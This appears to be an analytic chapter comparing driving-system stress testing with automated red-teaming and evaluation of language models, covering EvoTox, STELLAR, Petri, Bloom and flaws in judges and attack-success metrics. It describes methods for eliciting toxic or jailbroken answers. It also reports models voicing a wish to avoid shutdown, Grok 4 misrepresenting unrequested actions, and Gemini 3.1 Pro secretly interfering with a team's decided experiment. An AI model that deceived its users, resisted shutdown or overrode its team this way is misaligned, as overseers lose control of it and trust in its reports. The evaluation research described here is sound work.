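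$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[R(x)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{q_0(x)}\right],$$

where $q$ is the question writer in training, $q_0$ is its starting point and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $\log q_0(x)$ works like the log-probability in adaptive stress testing, since it favours inputs that are common under a reference distribution. The term $-\log q(x)$ rewards variety, which the reward in adaptive stress testing does not do.

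This objective has a known ideal solution, in which $q(x)$ is proportional to $q_0(x)\,e^{R(x)(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$. Compared with $q_0$, this solution raises the probability of a question with $r=0.99$, relative to a harmless one, by a factor of 1,000 under the strong penalty ($\alpha=0.4$) and about 46,000 under the weak penalty ($\alpha=0.3$). Real training only approximates this solution, but the calculation shows why a small change in $\alpha$ can concentrate the questions so heavily.

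The table shows that the share of offensive replies tripled between the strong and the weak penalty, while the share of unique three-word sequences fell from 60.5% to 23.3%. Under the weak penalty, most of the questions were versions of the one about invisibility, so the 42.3% failure rate largely measures one weakness. A developer could lower the rate sharply by fixing that weakness without fixing any others.

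In the ideal case, a tester could reverse the factor and recover how often each failure would occur under $q_0$. But the researchers had already trained the generator $q_0$ on successful provocations, so the tester would still learn little about how often ordinary users would encounter those failures.

Perez and colleagues also sampled whole conversations, 4,000 per method, with up to eight turns for each side. When the question writer had instructions or examples for provoking the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. Several offensive replies in a row also made another more likely. A search over single questions cannot find failures that depend on earlier turns. A conversation is similar to a crosswalk run in that each disturbance acts on a situation that earlier ones created.

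Researchers have continued to develop trained attackers, for example by adding rewards for novelty. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one such attacker. Another, ASTPrompter, adapts adaptive stress testing to prompts and rewards probable wording.

### Evolution by rewriting

When candidates are lists of numbers, an evolutionary search can mutate them by adding random noise from a bell curve. Discrete problems such as job scheduling needed their own mutation rules. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) use a language model to mutate prompts. Their program, EvoTox, searches for natural-sounding prompts that lead a chatbot to give toxic answers. It does not use crossover, because combining parts of two prompts does not naturally produce a meaningful third.

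A session starts with one question from HarmfulQA, a dataset of about 1,900 questions that could draw harmful answers. In each round, the generator model rewrites the current question five times, each time aiming for a different type of toxic answer: racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting or generally toxic. The target answers each version in a separate conversation. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives each answer six scores between 0 and 1, for categories such as insults and threats, and the search uses the highest of them. If the best rewrite scores at least as high as the current question, it replaces that question. The session ends after ten rounds, which amount to 50 tests.

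Corbo and colleagues tested four models with safety training: Mistral (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion), Vicuna (13 billion) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). They used three generators: Vicuna, a version of Vicuna without safety training, and the target itself. They ran 100 sessions for each pairing and compared the highest toxicity scores in each session.

The researchers compared EvoTox with random questions from HarmfulQA, two other collections of harmful requests, 80 known jailbreak templates (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and AutoDAN, a program that evolves such prompts automatically. AutoDAN requires the target model's token probabilities, so they left it out for DeepSeek-V3, which they treated as a closed system. In every comparison, a randomly chosen EvoTox session had a more than 90% chance of reaching a higher score than a randomly chosen session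 of the other method, counting ties as half. Jailbreak templates occasionally reached higher peak scores than EvoTox but did much worse on average.

Luck alone cannot explain EvoTox's lead over random questions. The most toxic of 50 random answers will look bad even if the search achieves nothing, but the random method also had 50 attempts. The comparison is still less decisive than it looks, because EvoTox optimises the Perspective score and the researchers ranked the methods by that same score. AutoDAN instead tries to avoid refusals, and it had the lowest refusal rate. Many HarmfulQA questions also concern topics such as hacking, where a harmful answer need not contain abusive language, but EvoTox rewrites them specifically to draw toxic language. A fairer test of the evolutionary part would be to produce 50 rewrites of the starting question without selecting among them. None of the baselines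 does this, so the results do not separate the benefit of evolution from that of rewriting.

Comparing the variants of EvoTox gives some idea of what feedback contributes. In one version, the generator also received information on how toxic the answer to the current question had been. Another version also halved scores above 0.35, the average level at which preliminary searches had stalled, to push the search towards new questions. Both reached higher peak toxicity than the basic version, but their typical results were mostly no better. Adding a history of the last five steps made the results significantly worse in every pairing of generator and tested model except the one in which DeepSeek-V3 tested itself. Corbo and colleagues suspect that the long context distracted the generator. The choice of generator mattered more than its size. The version of Vicuna without safety training did better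 as a generator than models that tested themselves.

Rewrites meant to elicit racist or homophobic answers were selected most often, with shares of up to about 32% and 30%, compared with 20% each if all five types were equally effective. The researchers interpret this as a common weakness of the models, but it may also reflect which kinds of language Perspective scores most confidently.

People checked the results in two surveys. In one, 30 psychologists and psychotherapists rated 60 answers for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers to the starting questions averaged 1.6 and answers to the evolved questions averaged 4.5, with moderate agreement among the raters. These ratings are the best evidence that EvoTox found real failures rather than quirks of the classifier. The raters saw no answers to jailbreak prompts, so their ratings do not show that EvoTox outperforms the jailbreak methods.

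In the other survey, 81 people from the researchers' own networks judged how fluent the prompts were. They compared ten pairs of prompts for each pair of methods, on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score meant that EvoTox's prompts were more fluent. The average was −0.14 against the original questions, 0.50 against jailbreak templates and 0.13 against AutoDAN. Evolution thus made the questions slightly less fluent, but they still read better than the templates. The result against AutoDAN is weak, since the raters agreed only slightly with each other. Fluency also doesn't show how often a prompt would occur in real use, because hardly any user may write a given sentence even if it is perfectly natural.

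### Prompt search and driving search compared

| | Driving search | EvoTox |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Physical quantities such as miss distance | A classifier's confidence that an answer is toxic |
| Step size | Adjustable, for example 3 km/h | One rewrite, with no fixed size |
| Cost per trial | 1.2 minutes in the emergency-braking test | Roughly 13 seconds on a desktop computer |
| Repeatability | Replaying the disturbances at the crosswalk reproduces the collision | The same prompt can get a different answer |

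A driving search can start with large steps and take smaller ones as it approaches a collision. EvoTox cannot control its step size. It has a generator rewrite the prompt and accepts whatever change results, so it cannot deliberately refine a prompt that has almost succeeded. Its score also gives less guidance than a distance does, because a Perspective score measures how confident the classifier is, not how toxic the answer is. An answer that scores 0.3 is not half as toxic as one that scores 0.6, whereas a gap of one metre is half a gap of two metres.

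A tester can try five or six prompts in the time it takes to run one simulation of the braking system. Generating the target's answer takes about 10 seconds and scoring it about 0.1 seconds, and writing new prompts adds 22% to 35% to the running time, depending on the target. But the target's answers vary randomly, and a tester who asks every question six times to estimate its elicitation probability loses the whole time saving.

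EvoTox tries each rewrite once. Repeating the whole session 100 times makes the comparison between methods more reliable, but it doesn't show how often any particular prompt would fail again.

### Driving-test tools applied to language models

Researchers who build tools for testing automated driving have also started to use them on language models. At BMW, this followed work with fixed test sets. *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) assessed the company's CarExpert assistant on human-written questions, with the owner's manual as the source of correct answers. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) let a search algorithm choose the questions instead. They built their program on OpenSBT, a framework for testing automated driving systems, and took the crossover and mutation settings for their safety tests from Ben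 Abdessalem and colleagues' emergency-braking study.

The search represents each prompt as a list of features. A request to an in-car navigation assistant has 13, including the type of venue, the cuisine, the minimum rating, the politeness of the wording, and imperfections such as filler words or words that speech recognition might confuse. The search changes the features, and a language model turns each combination into a request of up to 12 words. Ordered features such as ratings can move in steps, so the usual numerical operators work on them. The program swaps values at random for features without an order, such as cuisine, because numerical steps would treat an arbitrary numbering of the cuisines as meaningful.

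This reduces the space from an astronomical number of prompts to 11,664,000 combinations. Testing all of them at nine seconds each, the average in the study, would still take more than three years. As with driving parameters, the search cannot target a failure that no feature describes. The generator also sometimes writes a request that does not match the given features, and the same features can produce different sentences.

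Sorokin and colleagues also had to change the score. A verdict of safe or unsafe was too coarse to guide the search, so for the safety tests they had a language model grade each answer between 0 and 1 and used that verdict only for the final count. For the navigation tests, they scored the quality of the reply separately from whether the suggested venue matched the request. The program ranked requests by Pareto optimality, as in the pedestrian-warning test. It also removed prompts that were too similar to others, since different features can produce nearly identical sentences.

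Evolutionary search transferred well to language models. STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines, and up to 4.3 times as many. The baselines included random sampling and systematic combinations of features. Because all the methods used similar features and ran for the same time, this is better evidence that selection helps than the EvoTox comparison. In the safety tests, 27% of STELLAR's prompts led to failures in GPT-5-Chat and 80% in the much smaller Mistral 7B.

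The researchers sorted the failures they found in BMW's industrial navigation system into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years of experience testing such systems. He considered all nine realistic, and two were new to him: misread venue names and replies that exposed technical instructions to the driver. STELLAR produced 83% of the failures with misread names and 60% of those with technical instructions, and the simpler methods produced the rest.

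*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by the same team, covers more than a million tests on five systems, including assistants that control a car's windows, lights and climate. Guided search again found substantially more failures than random and combinatorial testing in nearly all configurations. A version that also rewarded tests for differing from earlier ones found fewer failures but more types of failure.

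Groups of features could also help weight failures, like the critical regions in the braking study. A carmaker with records of real requests could count how often drivers ask for each type of venue, use slang or leave out words, and weight each group's failure rate accordingly. STELLAR does not do this. Most of the more than 11 million combinations of features would never appear in the records, so the carmaker would have to merge groups or assume that features such as cuisine and politeness vary independently. For open-ended chatbots, it is much harder to find a short list of features that covers what people ask.

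## Test prompts and scenarios written by language models

Most of the searches described so far choose each new input based on how the system under test responded to earlier ones. A tester can also do without that feedback by describing a behaviour, such as flattering users, asking a language model to write a few hundred situations in which that behaviour might appear, and running them all. The zero-shot questions of Perez and colleagues were an early and very simple example.

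Optimisation moves towards the inputs on which a particular system does worst. A language model that writes test inputs from a description alone draws them from a proposal distribution $q(x)$ that doesn't depend on the system under test. Instead, $q$ depends on the model's training, the wording of the description and any examples the tester supplies. The sample will usually miss the worst case because nothing steers it there. It also doesn't represent ordinary use, because the tester asked for situations that bring out the behaviour and the model has no records of how often they arise.

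Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, show that the political slant of test questions depends heavily on which model writes them and how it is set up. They had Claude Opus 4.1 write 100 political questions for a test of bias, then changed the model and its settings. With GPT-5 as the writer, or with web search switched on, the questions became largely neutral. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Adding a few politically charged examples to the instructions produced charged questions on both sides. A chatbot that shows bias only in response to charged questions would presumably look much less biased on a test written by GPT-5.

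### Model-written evaluations

In December 2022, Ethan Perez, first author on the Gopher chatbot study, and colleagues at Anthropic made this approach systematic in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In the simplest version, a model wrote statements that someone with a given trait would agree with, and others that that person would reject. A second model estimated how likely each statement was to match its label, and the researchers kept the most likely matches. They then asked the system under test whether it agreed with each statement. Paid human raters checked samples, found them highly relevant, and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

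The team produced 154 datasets this way. Larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them, which is called sycophancy, and more often expressed a desire to acquire resources or preserve their goals. More training on human feedback led models to express stronger political opinions and a stronger desire to avoid being shut down.

The raters confirmed that the questions tested what they were labeled as testing, but this doesn't show how often people would ask them. The answers also show only what a model says. A model that picks "yes" on a question about avoiding shutdown may not try to avoid it when given tools and a task, so later systems simulate the whole situation.

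### An audit with Petri, step by step

Petri is an open-source program in which one language model tests another through a simulated conversation. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, when version 3.0 was released, the company passed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

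Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the current version of Petri with an example. A person first writes a seed instruction, a short brief in ordinary language. The example instruction tells the auditor, the model that runs the test, to play a user who is at the start of a manic episode and doesn't realise it. The auditor must see whether the target model will support the user's destructive plans.

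The auditor then writes the target's system message, here a generic one about being a helpful assistant, and declares any tools the scenario needs. It also invents the tools' results, so no real code runs. It writes the opening message as a user who has been awake for two days and wants help with a trip to Nevada after emptying a savings account that night. The target sees only the system message, the conversation and the tools. The auditor reads each reply and writes the next user message or tool result until it ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit.

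The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can return to the start, leave out the savings and ask for ideas for a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor retains a record of the abandoned branch.

Finally, a judge model reads the transcript, with the branches marked, and scores it from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, citing numbered messages as evidence. In the example, the transcript scores 6 for unprompted sycophancy. Separate scores for auditor failures and scenario realism help researchers discard bad audits.

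Rollback brings some optimisation back into the procedure. If a target goes along with the plan in 10% of attempts and the auditor tries three independent branches, about 27% of audits will contain at least one failure. The share of audits with a failure can therefore be higher than the share of conversations with one, and the gap may widen if the auditor learns from the branches it abandons.

The auditor's behavior also affects the test. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes early versions that asked leading questions, built obviously artificial scenarios or gave up after one refusal, and its developers call the balance they reached imperfect. They also found models rather weak at inventing scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variants of an existing seed. In practice, people outline a Petri suite and the auditor fills in the details. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on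 that runs the target inside a real coding agent, whose own system prompt and tools replace some of the details the auditor would otherwise invent.

### Bloom and the step from description to rate

Bloom automates the writing of scenarios, which Petri leaves to people. In the current version, which runs on Petri, the tester supplies a description of a behaviour and, optionally, example transcripts. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model first writes an analysis of how the behaviour might appear. It then generates scenarios, each with a setting, a system message for the target and, where the test involves actions, a set of tools. It can add variations that change one thing about a scenario, such as the user's name or the emotional pressure in a request. It also writes a guide for scoring the behaviour from 1 to 10. Petri's auditor then plays out each scenario for up to 15 turns,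 with rollback off by default.

Gupta and colleagues used the original version to test 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed to, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when acting as a judge. For each model and behaviour, they generated three suites of 100 conversations, with Claude Opus 4.1 in every role except the target's. Their main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Unlike an elicitation probability, this rate averages over many different situations. It generally varied little between suites generated from the same settings.

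Nobody knows the true frequency of these behaviours, so the team tested whether Bloom could distinguish models instructed to show ten odd behaviours, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects, from the same models without the instruction. It could for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences in behaviour, but it is no reason to think that a behaviour measured at 30% in the suite occurs at that rate elsewhere.

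### Recent Petri results

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports the most recent broad comparison. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran 181 seed instructions once on every target model. Three judges scored the 362 transcripts for each target, which gave 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it. The 1,086 scores overstate the evidence somewhat, because the judges scored the same transcripts and the auditors used the same seeds. For claims about new situations, the effective sample is closer to 181.

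Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri in two stages. They first searched for scenarios that led to serious misbehaviour, then held each scenario fixed and ran it 20 times per model. In one scenario, an AI agent at a laboratory objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one run, and ten other models never did.

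Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model fails. By the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a rate from 34% to 74%, and zero out of 20 with a rate of up to 16%. They also warn of a problem that more runs would not solve. They had refined this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may mean only that nobody had looked for the version most likely to make that model fail.

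### Scenario families for agents

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, generate tests for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. They divide unsafe behaviour into 16 types and write a specification, called a scenario family, for each. Each specification covers how the failure happens, what the agent has authority to do, a safe and a risky course of action, suitable tools, the kind of pressure a user applies, and the criteria for judging. Experts wrote seven complete scenarios per family. GPT-5.4 expanded these into 100 candidates, and automatic scoring and selection kept 60, giving 67 scenarios per family and 1,072 in all.

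In one scenario, an agent handles building permits. A summary lists all inspections as passed, but the underlying records list the fire inspection as pending. Over several turns, a simulated user urges the agent to rely on the summary because of a deadline, and the agent fails if it closes the permit.

Jia and colleagues tested 12 agents for up to four turns per run. They ran every scenario twice, once with a prompt that expressed trust in the agent and once with a warning about safety. The attack success rate, here the share of runs judged unsafe, averaged 47.1%. Two Claude models stayed below 10%, while Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 80%.

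Two annotators rated 160 of the generated scenarios for correct labels, realism and tool design, on scales from 1 to 5. In 307 of 320 assessments, all three ratings were at least 3 ("acceptable"). The researchers chose the ten scenarios per family by their order after filtering, not at random. If that order reflects the automatic quality scores, the scenarios left out may be worse. In a separate check of 160 runs, two people reading the same run agreed on whether it was unsafe 80.0% of the time, and individual verdicts matched those of the main judge, GPT-5.4, 78.1% of the time. GPT-5.4 also wrote the scenarios, built the tools and played the user, so its tendencies affect the result through all four roles.

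A scenario family resembles a functional scenario in driving tests, but GPT-5.4 writes finished scenarios directly from it, without first defining a logical scenario with parameters and ranges. Each new scenario changes the trade, the documents, the deadline and the user's tone together. If an agent passes one scenario and fails the next, testers can't easily tell which change mattered, and without a list of ranges they can't see what remains untested.

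A tester could supply the missing step for building permits by defining parameters such as the number of records that contradict the summary, the days left before the deadline and the number of times the user insists. A permit office could then count how often each combination occurs in its files. Bloom's variations partly do this, since they change one feature and keep the rest fixed, but "more emotional pressure" has no unit or upper limit. The 13 features in STELLAR's navigation tests are closer to a driving engineer's parameters.

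### Same model, different rate

A suite's failure rate is a weighted average. If a share $w_k$ of the scenarios belongs to type $k$, and the model fails in a share $r_k$ of those, the suite reports

$$R=\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

Only the $r_k$ depend on the model being tested, and they also depend on the auditor. Whoever writes the suite, whether a person or a model, sets the $w_k$. Each of the 16 families in Jia and colleagues' set has 67 scenarios, so each has a weight of one sixteenth. If they had kept only the five families with the highest failure rates, the average failure rate for the same 12 agents would have been 68.7%.

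Rewriting the scenarios can also change $r_k$. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic revised its seeds and added a filter on the auditor's behaviour to make the tests harder for models to recognise. Several unchanged models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. From the transcripts, the developers concluded that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more mundane material, and some models missed them.

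Results also depend on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues gave the same scenarios to four auditors, and one of the behaviours they tested was growing more peppy as a conversation goes on. With GPT-5 as the auditor, models instructed to do this scored only about 1 point higher than ordinary models, compared with about 6 points for the other auditors. The length of the conversation has no consistent effect. Claude models tended to favour themselves less as judges when the conversation went beyond a single turn, because they could take back a biased answer. But on 180 of Jia and colleagues' scenarios, raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the unsafe share from 43.3% to 49.4%.

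Anthropic calls the mix of seeds in Petri "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare models instead of relying on absolute scores. Comparison is safer, but the mix can also change the ranking. Suppose a test of flattery has two types of scenario. Model X flatters 40% of users who share a poem and 5% of those who share a business plan, while model Y flatters 20% and 10%. Model X has the higher overall rate only if poems make up more than 20% of the scenarios.

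| | Half poems, half plans | One tenth poems, nine tenths plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| Model Y | 15% | 11% |

Model X looks worse in the first suite and better in the second, although neither model has changed. Something similar happened when Gupta and colleagues varied the settings of their test for self-favouring judges on four Claude models. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings was 0.66 across different numbers of examples, 0.63 across conversation lengths and 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort for the evaluator. The finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased is fairly solid, since it held in nearly every configuration, but changing the reasoning effort considerably changed the order of the other three.

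Neither suite in the example measures how often model X flatters real users. If one real conversation in 1,000 involves a poem or a business plan, and model X flatters no one in other conversations, its real rate of flattery is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,500 conversations, depending on the mix of poems and business plans. Narrowing that range requires counting the real conversations of each kind. The calculation also assumes that real users press for praise about as hard as the auditor does.

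## Deciding what counts as a failure

A driving simulator tracks the position and shape of every object, so it can detect a collision by checking whether two of them touch. No such calculation shows whether a chatbot's answer is harmful or dishonest. Someone has to define those terms, and then a person, a classifier or another language model has to apply the definitions to the answer.

Tests of driving systems need judgement too, but at a later stage. The simulator can detect contact between a car and a pedestrian, but engineers also want to know whether the car should have driven differently, which they can't determine from geometry alone.

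### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes two faults in plain adaptive stress testing. It finds collisions that the car could not have avoided, and it keeps finding close copies of the same collision. Both faults arise because the reward favours any collision reached by ordinary movements, regardless of how well the car drove or how often the search has already found that collision.

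In a demonstration at a crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians, coming within half a metre counted as a failure. Plain adaptive stress testing found 25 failures, all of the same type, in which the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to it.

To address the first fault, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules under which no collisions would happen if everyone obeyed them. The rules start from a minimum safe distance. For a car approaching someone who is not moving along the road, and with no reaction delay, this is the braking distance

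$$d=\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is the braking that the rules demand. Corso and colleagues set $b$ at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, so a car at 25 miles per hour needs about 9 metres. A similar formula gives the safe distance sideways. A situation becomes dangerous once both distances are too short, and the one that became too short last determines what the car must do. If it was the distance along the road, the car has to brake. If it was the sideways distance, the car only has to stop moving sideways.

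The program can then label the car's behaviour at each time step as proper or improper. The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the share of improper time steps, $f_{\text{imp}}$, exceeds a chosen threshold. A run that ends without such a collision receives the large penalty, and a term based on $f_{\text{imp}}$ replaces the distance between car and pedestrian. The printed formula deducts more points for more improper driving, but the explanation implies the opposite, so this is probably a sign error. The penalty for unusual disturbances stays the same, so the search now looks for the most likely collision for which the car is to blame.

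Corso and colleagues trained one search policy with each reward in a scenario with a single pedestrian, drew 1,000 runs from each policy and kept the collisions. With the plain reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one such collision, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, the car drove improperly at some point in every collision run, and for more than a quarter of the time in most of them. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

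The same rules supplied both the reward and the measure of success, so the experiment shows that the search can follow the rules but gives less evidence that the rules assign blame correctly. The rules also include a reaction delay, which Corso and colleagues set to zero because their simulated car had none. With a one-second delay, the safe distance at 25 miles per hour would rise from 9 to about 22 metres, and the program would label different time steps as improper.

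For the second fault, they added a bonus for collisions whose paths differed from those already found. In the test with two cars and two pedestrians, this changed the 25 failures to 15 caused by a pedestrian, 4 caused by a car that braked too little, and 6 between the two cars. They left combining the two rewards to future work.

A car may not be to blame for a collision, having broken no rule, and still have had time to prevent it. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that, by acting about two seconds earlier, an ideal driving system could have avoided more than 90% of the accidents its method generated. Searches therefore don't inevitably produce unavoidable collisions, and how many they produce depends on the method, the scenario and how "unavoidable" is defined.

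*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) gives a simple numerical definition. A collision is avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or a clear distance ahead greater than

$$\frac{v^2}{2\times 6.5}+1.5$$

metres, with $v$ in metres per second. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 11 metres. The paper itself calls this weak evidence of a correctable fault, and a stationary car shows why. At zero speed the required distance is 1.5 metres, so if a pedestrian runs into the side of a stopped car with an open road ahead, the collision counts as avoidable. The responsibility rules would clear the same car.

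The choice between these definitions also changes the failure probability $P_{\text{fail}}$, because it changes which inputs count as failures. Engineers looking for something to repair can exclude collisions in which a pedestrian runs into a stopped car, but they have to include them when estimating how often people will get hurt.

### Why search makes judge errors worse

Suppose a language model has given 100,000 harmless answers and 100 bad ones. A judge flags all the bad answers, but also 1% of the harmless ones. Of the 1,100 flagged answers, 1,000, or 91%, are false alarms. This happens even without optimisation, because harmless answers are so much more common.

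An optimiser then builds on the flagged cases. It gets the same reward for a false alarm as for a real failure, so ten out of eleven of its starting points are false alarms. Random errors would do little damage, because judging the 1,100 answers a second time would leave only about ten false alarms. But a classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, and its errors tend to follow patterns. If a certain phrase triggers a false alarm, many other answers with that phrase will too, and the search can keep collecting rewards by eliciting it. The problem grows as models become safer, because real failures make up a smaller share of the flagged cases.

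The harmless reply about cats and friendship that scored 0.987 for toxicity probably came from this process. It is one of 14 different examples that *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* prints from its search against LLaMA2-7b-chat, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic answers. Other replies include the claims that college football is not a real activity (0.51) and that dogs cannot be in a dog's litter (0.67). Most of the replies are confused rather than abusive, although one denies that a Chinese cook has a personal life.

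The chatbot was instructed to explain itself whenever a question made no sense. The search found odd questions that triggered such explanations, and in several replies it stated what cats, dogs or children are "not capable of". The classifier was trained on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech, where statements about what a group cannot do are presumably often insults.

The paper reports 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from this chatbot. If the search generated about 40,000 prompts, as in the paper's comparable experiments, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would account for all 196. In a small pilot study, 16 people made 100 attempts to provoke the same chatbot, and none drew a reply that scored above 0.5. The researchers interpret this as a strength of automated search. It may also mean that people trying to provoke abuse don't think of asking harmless questions, such as whether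 their cat is a good friend.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,642 human labels on answers from four language models under five kinds of attack to examine the problem. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the wording, and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful. With enough attempts it will come across the judge's errors, even though it isn't designed to fool the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that it will flag at least one of 500 harmless answers to the same request. Another attack, GCG-REINFORCE, uses the judge's verdicts directly to choose the tokens it adds to a prompt.

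The human labellers saw only answers that one automated judge had flagged. The paper reports 1,437 of these as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. The counts fit the paper's remark that labels became rarer from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful end. If the counts are correct, 78% of the flagged answers were false alarms. On average, other judges distinguished the two groups only slightly better than chance. This result is relevant here because flagged answers are what a search returns. The judges would do better on a random sample of answers, which would contain many obvious refusals.

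### Faults in the simulator

A search can also find faults in the driving simulator. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a search for unsafe manoeuvres that uncovered 33 new bugs, some of them in the simulator rather than the driving system.

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ICSFuzz*, searched for faults in the CARLA simulator's collision detector. In one example, the corner of a car hits a bicycle's rear wheel and knocks the bicycle over, but the detector reports nothing. They started from collisions that the detector did report and changed the road users' behaviour in small steps. After each run, they checked whether the three-dimensional boxes around the two road users had overlapped without a report, which meant that the detector had missed a collision. When they used DriveFuzz to look for such cases, the detector had missed fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the collisions DriveFuzz found. Their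 own search found 10 to 20 times as many missed collisions, and the simulator's developers confirmed all of them.

The detector's error is a missed collision, the opposite of the false alarm in the cat example, and it affects a search differently. The search is rewarded for false alarms, so it produces more of them. But a missed collision looks like a safe run, so the search may abandon that situation and leave no sign that anything went wrong. Fu and colleagues could check the detector against the positions of the objects in the simulator, but there is no equivalent record for checking a toxicity classifier.

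### Comparing attack success rates

Papers on automated red-teaming usually summarise their results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rates in two papers often measure different things, even if both are called attack success rates.

One difference is the number of attempts. For example, two models might be given the same 100 harmful requests. Model A always complies with 30 of them and never with the other 70. Model B complies with each request 5% of the time.

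| | One attempt per request | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 30% |
| Model B | 5% | 92% |

Model A looks six times as vulnerable as Model B when an attacker gets one attempt, but Model B looks three times as vulnerable as Model A when an attacker gets 50. Both comparisons are correct. The first applies to a user who asks once, and the second to a program that can ask repeatedly.

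Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two measures. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older attack, GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers per request and used a scoring model to select one for the judge, while GCG got a single answer. With 392 attempts, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Generation Exploitation also varied sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under most settings. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but gave many requests that had almost no chance a small one, which was enough to succeed at least once when there were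 49 attempts.

In another test, Llama 2 7B Chat received each plain harmful request 50 times, with no attack added, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new attack that uses many attempts should have to do better than simply repeating the request.

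The requests also differ. The earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. It reported a success rate above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. Success rates are also hard to compare between topics, because the requests on one topic may be harder to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such a comparison would be meaningful if the requests followed the distribution of harmful requests from actual users, which is part of the exposure model that testers usually lack.

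Finally, a judge may make different errors on different models. If a model's true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. In an example from the paper, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first model's real failures and 16% of its harmless answers, but 90% and 30% of the second's.

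In practice, the choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Second judges, human samples and replay

A second judge can check the answers the first one flags, but this helps less if the two judges make the same mistakes. In the example with 1,100 flagged answers, a second judge with independent errors would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about ten. If the second judge also wrongly flags half of them, 500 remain, and five out of six answers that both judges flag are still false alarms.

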